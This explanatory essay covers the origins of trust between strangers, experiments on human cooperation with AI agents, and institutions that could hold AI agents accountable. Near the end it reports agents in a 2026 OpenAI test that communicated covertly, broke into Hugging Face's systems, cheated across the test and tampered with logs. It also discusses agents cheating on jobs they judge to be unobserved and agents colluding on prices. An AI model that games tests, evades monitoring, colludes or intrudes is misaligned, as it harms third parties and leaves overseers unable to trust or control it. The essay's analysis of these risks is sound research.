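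They also tried to separate the Church's influence from that of Roman rule and early wealth. Within Europe, they adjusted for Roman roads, population density in the year 500 (as a sign of prosperity before the programme), and medieval monasteries and universities. None of these explained the link between exposure and trust.

State power is harder to rule out. The researchers adjusted for membership of the Carolingian Empire in some models and used it in place of Church exposure in others. The substitution makes sense if the empire mattered because it enforced the marriage rules. But the Frankish kings also ran courts, collected taxes and appointed officials, so the same result could support the view that strong government teaches people to trust strangers.

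### Missions in Congo

Schulz and colleagues concede that history offers no decisive natural experiment on the medieval Church, but a more recent case comes closer to one. Henrich describes a study by Bergeron of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who belong to the same ethnic groups and live in the same city, but were born in different villages. Some of these villages were near a Christian mission that has since been abandoned, and others were far from one. Exposure to the missions loosened kinship ties and changed people's moral psychology. Henrich thinks Bergeron makes a persuasive case that missionaries didn't simply choose villages whose people were already different.

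Comparing people of one ethnic group in one city removes the influence of language, national wealth and ancient history, which complicate the European evidence. But missions also brought schools, and Schulz and colleagues cite research showing that missions raised education and prosperity on several continents. A villager who learned to read at a mission could have become more trusting for that reason. The Congolese result therefore shows that a church can change families within a few generations, but it is less clear that its marriage rules made people more trusting. The bans on cousin marriage in American states are better evidence of what a marriage rule does, because they changed only the rule, but the study of them did not measure trust.

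### Which strangers?

Agustín Fuentes, an anthropologist at Princeton, objects in a commentary on Henrich's book that Henrich says almost nothing about the Atlantic slave trade, colonial conquest and the racial theories that justified them, though these involved the same societies that had supposedly learned to be fair to strangers. He asks whether the psychology Henrich describes might even have helped to produce them. He also doubts that words such as "trust" and "fairness" mean the same thing in every culture researchers compare.

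Henrich replies that conquest and slavery also marked the Inca, the Aztecs, the Persians, the Romans and many others, so they need explaining themselves and can't be the first cause of Europe's wealth. This reply is somewhat persuasive about wealth but less so about cooperation, since a Dutch or English merchant could deal honestly with a foreign buyer he had never met and still treat enslaved Africans as cargo. The surveys measure how far Europeans trust strangers now, and they can't show when, or for whom, that trust began.

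## How do people and AI agents treat each other in cooperation games?

People often cooperate less with a partner they think is a machine than with a human stranger, even when both have treated them equally well. Psychologists call this gap the machine penalty. It is large in some experiments and absent in others, so norms for human strangers only partly carry over to machines.

People who are fair to strangers out of habit will probably treat a machine much like a person. Those who are fair because they would feel bad about hurting somebody have less reason to be fair to a machine, unless they think it, or a person behind it, can lose something.

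### Bots that lost their advantage

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or a bot. They told some players the truth about their partner and lied to others, to separate the effect of how the partner played from the effect of what players believed it was. As Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) recount in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, the bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned they were playing with a bot.

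Those players may have doubted that a bot would cooperate. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this with nine experiments that recorded both people's expectations and their choices. People expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans. They still cooperated less with AI, but only when cooperating less served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

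One of the games, a trust game, most clearly rules out distrust as a reason for not cooperating. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points for each player, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. She already knows that her partner has trusted her. Among the American second players, 75% chose 70 points each when their partner was a human, and 34% did when their partner was an AI.

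### Americans and Japanese

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the trust game and a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the earlier study. They told players that the AI was being developed to weigh the outcomes of its decisions much as people do. The program actually cooperated at random, as often as human players in the same role had. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

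| Decision | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts the second | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player returns the trust | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Japanese second players returned an AI's trust 10 percentage points less often than a human's. With only about 70 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but the true gap could also be as large as 26 points. Karpus and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the gap in the trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was less certain.

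Japanese players who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. Karpus and colleagues mention the Japanese tradition that objects can have souls as a possible reason, but they also cite a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea saw robots less positively than Westerners did.

The United States and Japan are both rich market economies, so market integration can hardly explain the contrast. Earlier research found Americans more trusting of human strangers than Japanese people in some games, but here the Americans were the ones who exploited the machine. Fairness to human strangers and fairness to machines therefore seem to be partly separate norms.

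### Who loses when a machine loses?

People seem to think less about a machine's mind than about a person's, and players don't feel guilty towards a partner they see as having no mind. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) cites brain-imaging studies in which a region linked to guessing other people's intentions was active when people played against humans but not against a machine. A region linked to negative emotions also responded more strongly to unfair offers in the ultimatum game when they came from a human than from a machine.

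A person may still receive the machine's winnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what players were told about them. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, players were substantially more generous and more inclined to return favours when they knew that a human would get the machine's money. This difference in instructions may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Who gets the money also matters outside the laboratory, because a program that bargains for a shopkeeper is earning money for a person, although the customer may not think of him.

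People can cooperate with humans and AI agents at similar rates but defect against them for different reasons. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri found that 52% of players cooperated with humans and 49% with AI agents, a difference that could be due to chance. But players who defected against an AI were more likely to be exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate, while those who defected against a human were more likely to be protecting themselves.

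### When people and machines can talk

The early bots could say little or nothing, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can discuss a game, make promises and answer objections. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) ran a laboratory experiment with 234 people to test whether this matters. Most of them played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each game had a 4 in 5 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average.

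People playing with an AI cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it. One chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. A fourth group chatted before every round with another person and cooperated about 8 points less than people did with the AI. That difference was borderline statistically significant and faded in the later games. People showed no sign of cooperating less with the AI than with another person.

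Two features of the design limit what this shows. Everyone who played another human could talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 49% against a silent AI was lower than it would have been against a silent human. The payoffs also made cooperation profitable. Two cooperators earned 30 points each per round, two defectors earned 17 each, and someone who defected against a cooperator earned 37. GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. Over five rounds against such a partner, a person who always cooperates can expect 150 points (5 × 30), while one who always defects can expect 105 (37 + 4 × 17). A player who understood this would cooperate out of self-interest, even with no concern for the machine.

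Players in the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemmas in Japan and the United States had no such reason to cooperate, because each pair met only once. The two results are therefore consistent, with many people exploiting a machine when they face no consequences and cooperating with it when it can reciprocate.

People also used different strategies with human and AI partners. With a human, the most common was tit-for-tat, which best described 40% of players. With an AI, tit-for-tat was absent and 40% of players always cooperated, compared with 15% with a human. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects, because players who never see a defection don't show whether they would punish it.

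### Should the machine be kind or fair?

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players changed partners every round, so they couldn't expect a partner to return a favour later, and they exchanged messages before each round. Some students played with other students, and others played with agents built on the language model GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. The selfish agent cared only about its own score, the cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one but leaned slightly towards its own.

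When students knew they were playing machines, they cooperated as much with the fair agents as with human partners, but less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones. The cooperative agents kept their promises and never exploited anyone. Many students seem to have taken advantage of them to earn points, believing they would cooperate regardless. In surveys afterwards, students who had played with the cooperative agents were split over whether other people would return the agents' cooperation or exploit it.

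The fair agents were less predictable and sometimes broke a promise. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their word. But the curve combines three kinds of agent that also differed in how they argued and when they defected, and the researchers say their findings are correlations, so the result is not a reason to build slightly dishonest agents. A simpler explanation is that students learned over ten rounds which kind of agent they were facing, and exploiting the kindest one looked safest.

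Students agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other students, but they also broke those agreements more often, so overall cooperation rates were about equal. They broke more agreements with the fair agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy than human partners.

### Rewards, punishments and groups

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied nearly 2,000 people in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, players chose how many tokens to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each token returned 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. Every player was human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference between those players and the rest therefore came from what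 they believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought all their partners were machines. Each range is a 95% confidence interval.

| What players could see and do | Machine penalty, in tokens |
|---|---|
| See only what the group gave in total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
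| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also choose between rewarding and punishing | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but it took both to close the gap. When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were machines gave less in the round after receiving two or three rewards. Makovi and colleagues suggest they were testing whether the rewards would keep coming. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though players hardly ever punished anyone. The researchers found the pattern after looking at the data, so it needs a fresh test.

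Compared with having only one of the two tools, having both also narrowed the gap by raising contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowering contributions to supposed humans by 1.0. The decrease could be due to chance, but it makes up about a third of the narrowing. For someone who wants people to cooperate more with machines, only the 1.8-token increase is relevant.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied groups of three humans and a program, which the researchers introduced as either a human or an AI. Over ten rounds, the program gave all of its 100 tokens, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Players saw only the group's total.

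Labelling a group member as an AI made almost no difference to how much people contributed. Among 236 people, contributions were 0.4 tokens lower in groups with an AI-labelled member, and a formal test indicated that the true difference was smaller than 5 tokens either way. A person's own contribution in the previous round and the contributions of others did predict how much that person gave. When players later faced a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, those from groups with a supposed AI cooperated about as often as the rest.

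This is good evidence that one machine need not spoil a group, but it is weakened by how little people reacted to the program's behaviour. Contributions barely changed whether the program gave everything or nothing, although the difference was worth 37.5 tokens a round to each player. If people hardly reacted to a member who gave nothing, it is not very surprising that they didn't react to a label. The main regression also treated the three people in a group as separate evidence, although they influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. Mutzner and colleagues did not register the 5-token limit in advance.

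### Why pairs and groups may differ

Mutzner and colleagues give reasons why the penalty appears in pairs but not in their groups. Players who see only a total cannot tell what the AI did, and the two other humans reduce the effect of whatever it does. The researchers also think a human majority maintains the norm.

The experiment by Makovi and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. Its first condition also showed players only the total contribution, and people who believed that all three partners were machines still gave less than those who believed they were human. So hiding individual contributions is not enough to remove the difference. In some extra groups, the researchers told players that only one or two partners were machines, and those groups gave as much as the all-human ones. The number of humans therefore seems to matter more than how much players can see of each other's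 contributions.

One likely reason is that a player in a group can't cheat the machine without also cheating people. In Mutzner's game, each token a player keeps reduces every other member's payoff by 0.375 tokens. Two of the three other members are human, so two-thirds of the loss falls on people, whereas in a pair all of it falls on the machine. This explanation would also fit the finding that players treat a machine better when a human receives its earnings.

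### How language models play

AI agents usually treat people well in these games. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. But GPT-5.2 was less forgiving than people and punished defections for longer.

Anwar and Georgalos cite several studies in which language models cooperated substantially more than humans across a range of similar games. The models' strategies were also more alike than people's. In other work they cite, two GPT-3.5 agents playing each other cooperated at about the same rate whether their game was likely to continue or to end soon. GPT-4 also ignored how likely another round was. Agents that ignore this risk a mismatch between their behavior and their setting, like the one that exposes a villager to cheats when he moves to a port. Those models are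 old, and GPT-5.2 played only games with a 4 in 5 chance of continuing, so the GPT-5.2 experiment cannot show whether newer models adjust.

Atari and colleagues argued in *Which Humans?* (2023) that language models' answers to psychological tests are closest to those of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The high cooperation rates in later games do not settle whether this resemblance extends to sharing money, because a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma may cooperate out of fairness or because he expects his partner to cooperate.

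The dictator and ultimatum games would be a better test. In both, one player divides a sum of money, but only in the ultimatum game can the other player veto the split. The models could be compared with the 15 populations that Henrich and colleagues studied. A model that always gave half in the dictator game would be close to the average in rural Missouri, but it would not show the variation among people there. Its replies to ultimatum offers might be more informative, since some people in New Guinea refused offers of more than half, which a model that had learned only the norms of American students would be unlikely to do.

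Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret, because a model that types "50" gives up nothing, unlike a villager who gives away a quarter of a day's wage. Its answer is closer to a survey reply than to a choice in a game with real money. The answer also depends on the instructions. Wang and colleagues used the same GPT-4 for all three characters, and changing the description made it selfish, cooperative or fair. The norms a shop's chatbot follows may therefore come as much from the shop's instructions as from the text the model learned from.

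### Who has not played yet

Most experiments on cooperation between people and machines have recruited players in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain. Among the newer studies, Wang's players were Chinese students, and more than a third of Mutzner's were South Africans, although they all worked on an online platform. None of these experiments includes foragers or herders like those in the studies of market integration, for whom the results could go either way. People who already give human strangers little might give machines only slightly less, because they have less to take away. But people who depend on relatives might give a machine even less than they give a human stranger, because it has no family.

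The experiments are also short. Even in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who played seven games could expect only about 35 rounds in all, and none of the studies described here followed a person who had dealt with the same agent for months. People's habits towards machines may depend on what daily life rewards, as David Rand's theory of social heuristics would suggest. Someone who mostly gives orders to obedient software might learn to take advantage of it, but a buyer might learn to be honest with a supplier's agent that keeps a record of every late payment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-term change in mixed populations of people and machines among the field's open questions.

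## What can these institutions teach about norms for people and AI agents?

The most useful lessons from these institutions are about accountability. Merchants could trust strangers when someone kept records of who had cheated, or when a group with something to lose was held responsible for its members. Both arrangements are harder to set up for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as one that finds and buys goods for its owner.

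*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that AI agents on the open internet do not form a society, however often they interact, because they lack shared rules, a way to settle disputes, and penalties. Their position is much like that of traders in a port without a court. Several authors have compared possible remedies with older ones, including merchants' records, ships that courts can arrest, and medieval outlawry. The comparisons with watchful gods, family loyalty and the Church's marriage rules are inferences from the history and deserve less confidence.

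### Records that a cheat can't escape

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare AI agents to merchants who traded before modern states regulated markets. They cite research by Milgrom, Greif and others on how such merchants kept records and formed exclusive clubs, and argue that AI agents will need digital institutions of their own. Those institutions will first need a way to identify agents. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its people in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them, and Athens let only registered citizens own land and use the courts. No comparable system yet exists for identifying AI agents.

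The judge in Milgrom's model could punish a cheat only because the cheat kept the same name. People find it difficult to change identity because they have bodies, relatives and neighbours. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues call this difficulty "identity friction" in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) and point out that an AI agent lacks it. A punished agent could clone itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes an indebted company and opens another.

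In the judge example, an honest deal earned a merchant 10 coins, cheating earned 30, and other merchants' refusal to deal with a known cheat cost him 40 in later profits. An agent that can register again under a new name for 5 coins avoids that later loss, so cheating earns it 25 coins, compared with 10 for honesty. Honesty earns more only if a new identity costs more than 20 coins. But honest newcomers have to pay that price too, and since each deal leaves them 8 coins after the judge's fee, they would need three deals to earn it back.

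Leibo and colleagues describe ways to make a new identity less useful without charging everyone so much. A registry could tie each agent to a human operator, require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it misbehaves, and put new agents on probation if their operator has a bad record. The few companies that train the largest language models could also refuse to serve agents without valid credentials.

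It is less obvious how long a bad record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Permanent records deter cheating, but they can also drive customers towards a few old agents with long, favourable histories, leaving good newcomers without work. In the theoretical work that Hadfield and Koh cite on agents that can falsify their records, cooperation always breaks down among those who stay in the market for a long time but can sometimes survive among those who stay for a moderate time.

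A registrar could also sell a clean record to a cheat, the form of corruption that Milgrom and colleagues could not prevent. As a partial remedy, Törnberg (2026) proposes in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that those who judge agents' work should record their decisions and reasons, and that agents' operators should be able to appeal to someone independent. He admits that an appeal can repeat the original bias.

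### Making somebody answer for the agent

Under the community responsibility system, a medieval town had to make its merchants pay their debts abroad or risk losing its trade. For AI agents, the company that develops or deploys them could take the town's place. Suppose a developer's agents earn it 400 a year on a trading platform, and one of them cheats a customer of 100. If the platform threatens to exclude all of them, the developer is better off repaying the customer. A developer whose agents earn only 50 a year would leave the platform instead, so the threat works best against companies with a lot of continuing business there.

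Replacing the town with the developer is an inference from Greif's account, but Leibo and colleagues describe a similar arrangement. In one of their two systems, an agent may operate only if it has a supervisor, colleagues and an organisation, which may themselves be AI agents or human groups. An agent that does harm faces the heaviest penalty, but its supervisors may lose some of their capacity, its colleagues may go on probation, and newer agents from the same lineage may face closer checks, so each of them has a reason to restrain it. Leibo and colleagues take this idea from Confucian ethics. They also compare excluding an agent from trade to outlawry, in which a medieval court withdrew the law's protection from an offender and let private people punish him.

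A developer can retrain an agent, whereas a town like Florence could threaten a debtor but not change his character. Holding the developer responsible therefore puts pressure on whoever is best able to prevent the next offence. Users should face pressure too. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to behave dishonestly when they delegated a task to a machine, and preferred designs that let it cheat without their having to ask. An owner who tells his agent only to maximise profit could benefit from its lies and claim that he never wanted any.

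The law makes this kind of responsibility difficult to impose. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an agent with a vague instruction to make money may do many unforeseeable things. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), lawyers apparently agree that a program can't be an agent in the common-law sense, so the ordinary rules about employers and their representatives do not automatically apply. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the companies behind agents must be responsible for them, but warns that relying too much on agency law could lead courts to treat the software as a legal person.

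*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that when many agents from different companies work together, the chain of responsibility may not end with a single party, as can happen in a large corporation.

Leibo and colleagues worry most about agents with no identifiable owner. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies. For such cases they point to maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or disable its software. They also mention the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with, which limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. An AI agent could carry a similar deposit or insurance. But the limit protects the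 owner at the victims' expense. If an agent with a deposit of 50 causes a loss of 500, the victims are left 450 short.

Collective penalties also fall on the innocent. A business that uses its agent carefully could find it suspended because another customer of the same developer was careless. Careful businesses might then want individual liability, as rich medieval merchants did.

### Good conduct when nobody is looking

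Records and liability work only if somebody discovers the offence. A trader who believed a god was watching him had a reason to be honest even when no person could discover his cheating. The corresponding question for an AI agent is whether it behaves well when it has no reason to think anyone is checking.

Suppose a developer secretly tests an agent on one job in 20. Cheating on a job gains the agent 1 point towards its goal, but it loses 30 if the developer catches it. If it cannot tell tests from real jobs, its expected penalty for cheating is 1.5 points, which is more than the gain, so it does better to be honest every time. Like the believing trader, it behaves as if it were always watched. If it learns to recognise the tests, it can cheat safely on the other 19 jobs, even though the developer tests it as often as before. Hadfield and Koh suggested in 2025 that agents would be unable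 to distinguish the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. An institution that depends on this is as fragile as one that depends on belief in a god, since either can fail once the agent or the trader starts to doubt that it is being watched.

It is also unclear what an AI agent would fear. The trader wants to avoid illness, but retraining deters an agent only if its goals give it a reason to avoid being changed. Leibo and colleagues list reform among the purposes of a sanction, and reform can correct an agent's future behaviour without frightening it. A developer who finds one dishonest act can retrain the agent to change the disposition behind it. That makes secret tests more useful than the analogy with gods suggests, provided that the training makes the agent honest and not just better at spotting tests.

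Collective punishment does not solve the problem of keeping agents honest on unobserved jobs. Leibo and colleagues compare its effects to dishonour or shame, but this kind of honesty requires something closer to guilt. Nobody knows whether developers can reliably train such a disposition.

### Favouring one's own kind

Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models tend to prefer text written by language models to text written by people, which may be a parallel to family loyalty. If companies use models to choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write their own letters may lose out to people who let a model write for them.

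When a model favours text written by its copies, the outcome resembles favouritism towards relatives, but the cause may be quite different. A man in a lineage knows who his cousins are and faces consequences if he betrays them. A model may just like a familiar style without recognising who wrote it. The genetic rule for helping relatives, r > c/b, describes what natural selection favours. Developers shape models in other ways, so the rule doesn't show that identical copies (r = 1) should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

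Copies of one model can cause trouble even without any loyalty to one another. Suppose a reviewer misses a serious mistake one time in five. Five independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 times, but five copies of one model that make the same errors would all miss it one time in five. Törnberg therefore proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a supplier could deliberately sell competing shops agents that are good at keeping prices high when they meet one another.

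The medieval Church's ban on marrying cousins may have pushed people to form ties outside the clan, and a rule against AI agents supervising their own copies would have a similar purpose. The comparison adds little support for such a rule, because the case for mixing models is that copies tend to make the same errors and so miss each other's mistakes, which would be true whatever the history.

### What repeated trade teaches, and to whom

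Trade seems to make people fairer to strangers when both sides gain and can trade with someone else instead. *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society* (2025) proposes a model in which simple exchanges between agents grow into norms, institutions and markets without a designer. It is a proposal for simulations, so it shows at most how this could happen.

The history of these institutions suggests giving both people and machines something to lose when they deal with each other. This might reduce the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. For example, a buyer has more reason to be honest with a supplier's agent if it can refuse his next order. But repeated dealing encourages cooperation between any parties who meet often, and in some markets those parties are competitors, who may learn to collude.

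Two petrol stations run by pricing programs might each earn 50 a day if both charge a high price and 30 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns 70 that day. If undercutting leads to low prices from then on, keeping the price high is more profitable whenever the chance of another day's competition is above 1/2, and for petrol stations it is close to 1. The prospect of future dealings gives neighbours a reason to be honest, but it also keeps prices high at drivers' expense. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to charge more than competitive prices, and evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

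Drivers are outsiders to this cooperation, and designers of AI agents have paid outsiders little attention. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists have good ideas about making an agent do what its user wants, but have neglected loyalty and the third parties who deal with the agent, both central to the law of agency.

### What populations of AI agents do on their own

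Researchers have begun to study groups made up entirely of AI agents. Gupta and colleagues had agents fish from a shared lake. In each round the agents decided how hard to fish, could pay to punish others, saw how well their peers were doing, and then proposed and voted on a rule for the group. The researchers did not tell them how the lake worked. If a lake can hold at most 100 tonnes of fish and the agents leave 50 after fishing, it grows back by

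growth rate × 50 × (1 − 50/100),

which is 5 tonnes at the study's low growth rate of 0.2 and 15 tonnes at its high rate of 0.6. Agents that take more than this shrink the stock, and agents that take too little starve.

The researchers first tried the game with programs that followed fixed formulas. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the programs cooperated less and the fish ran out faster. They then used seven language models and gave each agent an opening belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the poor lake, groups of larger models lasted longer if they began with unselfish beliefs, while smaller models failed early whatever beliefs they were given. In the rich lake, unselfish groups of smaller models sometimes starved while fish were plentiful.

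In the rich lake, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups survived, compared with 2% for the mix of opening beliefs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, often reached the limit of 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. In the poor lake, neither factor explained much by itself, at 6% and 2%.

Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the system for three of the models. Groups lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could neither see their peers' success nor vote on a rule, 18 when they could only see their peers' success, and 27 when they could only vote. Seeing peers' success may have helped so little because agents imitated whoever had just overfished. The average over all versions was 21, so groups with both features must have lasted about 23 if each version had the same number of runs. An agreed rule therefore seems to have helped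 these agents more than copying the successful did. The researchers never switched off punishment for the language models, so the study does not show whether those agents need sanctions. It also had only ten runs per setting, and newer models may behave differently.

Conventions can also form without a vote. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) cites experiments by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) in which groups of agents developed conventions and collective biases. Suppose 100 agents each score a point whenever they and a partner choose the same name for an object. If 55 of them happen to say "blue", that name succeeds slightly more often, so others switch to it and it succeeds even more often. Everyone may end up using a name that was barely more popular at the start. The same process could turn a slight preference for one kind of customer into a rule the whole group follows, although no designer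 chose it.

AI agents don't always sustain cooperation. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation where agents can leave documents and other objects for one another, the agents built institutions and recorded norms under favourable conditions, but their societies collapsed under others. The review *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) notes that agents can cooperate well in the short term and still fail to protect what they will need later.

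### Cooperation against outsiders

An incident in July 2026 shows why cooperation among agents is not enough. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. As Törnberg recounts, the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and developed shared conventions. To find out how the tests worked, about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

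The agents also cooperated against the people testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by Greenblatt and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results, and tried to tamper with logs.

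This resembles parochialism, but it may not have involved loyalty. The agents had similar tasks, and sharing a file takes a program almost no time or resources, whereas a merchant had to spend time writing a letter to warn others about a cheat. When helping takes so little, the dilemma that makes cooperation difficult for people nearly disappears.

The incident also qualifies the claim in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that researchers can generally observe agents' internal states and messages, unlike those of human societies. The agents' messages existed in writing, but the attack still happened. Access to messages can help developers stop an attack only if they read them in time.

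After an incident, somebody has to establish what happened, and the judge in Milgrom's model always does. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company that investigates itself is like a town court judging its own citizen in a dispute with a foreigner. The threat of lost trade made those courts fairer only when foreigners could tell that they had been cheated.

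### Copies, designers and speed

The historical institutions depended on facts about people that do not hold for AI agents. Some of these institutions become unnecessary because two programs can read each other's code before they deal, and merchants had no equivalent. Suppose both players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma submit the same program: "If my partner's program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." Both cooperate, and with the costs and benefits used earlier (c = 1, b = 3) each earns 2. If one player switches to any other program, the partner's program defects and the player who switched earns 0 at best. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that cooperation of this kind is stable even if the players never meet again. It works only if the displayed code is the code that runs, so somebody trustworthy may still have to check.

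Developers also choose their agents' dispositions. Milgrom's model assumes merchants are selfish and looks for rules that make them honest anyway. A developer could try to build an honest agent instead, but may have little reason to. Suppose two businesses send agents to bargain over 100. Two fair agents get 50 each. A tough agent gets 70 against a fair one's 30. Two tough agents waste part of the sum in deadlock and get 35 each. Each business earns more by sending a tough agent, whichever kind the other sends, but if both do, they lose 30 between them. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom. They add that developers cannot be sure what goals their training has produced.

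Competition between businesses might reward honest agents instead, much as competition between groups may have spread cooperative norms among people. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies that idea to companies using the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition within them:

average fitness × change in the trait = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups.

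Here a covariance measures how strongly having more of the trait is associated with spreading faster. Suppose 80% of agents in firm A and 20% in firm B are honest. Customers prefer A, which grows by 30% while B shrinks by 30%. The between-group part is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Inside both firms, managers copy whichever agents earn most, so each dishonest agent leaves 0.5 more copies than an honest one. The within-group part is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08. The share of honest agents rises by 0.01, from 50% to 51%. If each dishonest agent left 0.6 more copies than an honest one, the share would fall.

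Han and colleagues describe a similar process in which people select among AI systems by using some more than others and by rating their answers during training. Which behavior spreads depends on what people reward. Customers may reward an agent that gets them a bargain more than one that treats the other side fairly, and the person on the other side usually has no say.

Another difference is that customs take centuries to spread by one group replacing another, whereas developers can release a new model within months. A rule that suits this year's agents might not suit next year's. But rapid change also lets researchers try many rules quickly. Han and colleagues think simulations with chatbots could give insights into changes that took human societies millennia.

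The historical evidence is also skewed, because successful institutions leave more records. Suppose 50 towns set up a merchants' court and 50 did not, and ten towns of each kind prospered. If scribes wrote mainly in prosperous towns, historians would find the ten courts in towns that prospered but none of the 40 in towns that didn't. Courts would look useful even though they made no difference. Even the successes are in doubt, since historians found princes' courts at the Champagne fairs where economists had imagined a private judge.

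### How much carries over?

The argument that these lessons apply to AI agents rests on incentives. A program can weigh the profit from cheating against later losses as well as a Florentine merchant could, because doing so takes no conscience, religion or family feeling. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein (2024) that courts could deter AI agents that own property, as they deter people and corporations, because the agents would have something to lose. People will also own most agents, at least for now, and owners respond to losing money as merchants did.

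*Governance by Design* (2026) takes the comparison much further. It argues that human societies need courts, schools and political bodies as well as markets, and proposes sixteen institutions for societies of agents, including one to allocate investment. It presents them as a checklist of functions, which is easier to defend than copying human institutions, but programs may not need all the functions that human societies do.

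The case against applying these institutions to AI agents is strongest for those that work through human minds. Fear of divine punishment, shame before relatives and habits learned at a market stall all depend on people who grow up in a community and cannot escape their past. An AI agent may start with norms its developer chose and lose them at the next update. Even the threat of future losses works only if the agent lasts long enough to suffer them and has goals that they would set back. The medieval institutions also supported cooperation that did nothing for outsiders or harmed them.

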